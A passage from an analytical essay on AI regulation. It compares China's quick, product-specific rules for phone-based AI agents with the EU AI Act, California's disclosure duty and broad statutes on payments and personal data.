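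Others, including Graylin after the Shanghai conference, think China polices speech but does little to regulate AI safety. Sheehan and Singer take the more measured view that control of politically sensitive content is the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns.

This view looks dated for the phone agent. It describes the CAC's test well, but the MIIT notice, which came after both accounts, concerns fraud, permissions and data, and the largest possible fine in the example is for a privacy failure. The view is much stronger for dangers outside the example, such as a model helping someone with a pathogen. EU law requires the supplier of a sufficiently powerful model to assess that risk, and California requires a large developer to publish how it does so, while China has no binding duty to test for it.

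The timing of recent rules supports the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng, who prefers step-by-step rules to an early general law. ByteDance's phone assistant went on sale in December 2025, and a rule for such phones followed eleven months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems still do not apply. Broad categories are also hard to apply. Al-Maamari cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 18% were high-risk under the EU's scheme, 42% were low-risk and 40% could not be placed with confidence.

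Regulating quickly has drawbacks, however. Doubao and Qwen removed even characters that the companion measures probably exempted. Rules written for a current product can also miss later products, or even earlier ones. The MIIT notice covers agents that come with a phone, but not OpenClaw, which runs on people's own computers and had alarmed Chinese officials months earlier.

The laws on payments and personal data helped the phone owner most, though they were not made quickly or for AI. They are not limited to particular technologies, so they applied to the assistant from its first day. This supports having broad statutes, though not necessarily a broad AI statute. China's fast rules also depend on broad statutes. The MIIT could act within a year because the State Council had required a licence for phones since 2000, but no such licence exists for an agent that people download to a laptop.
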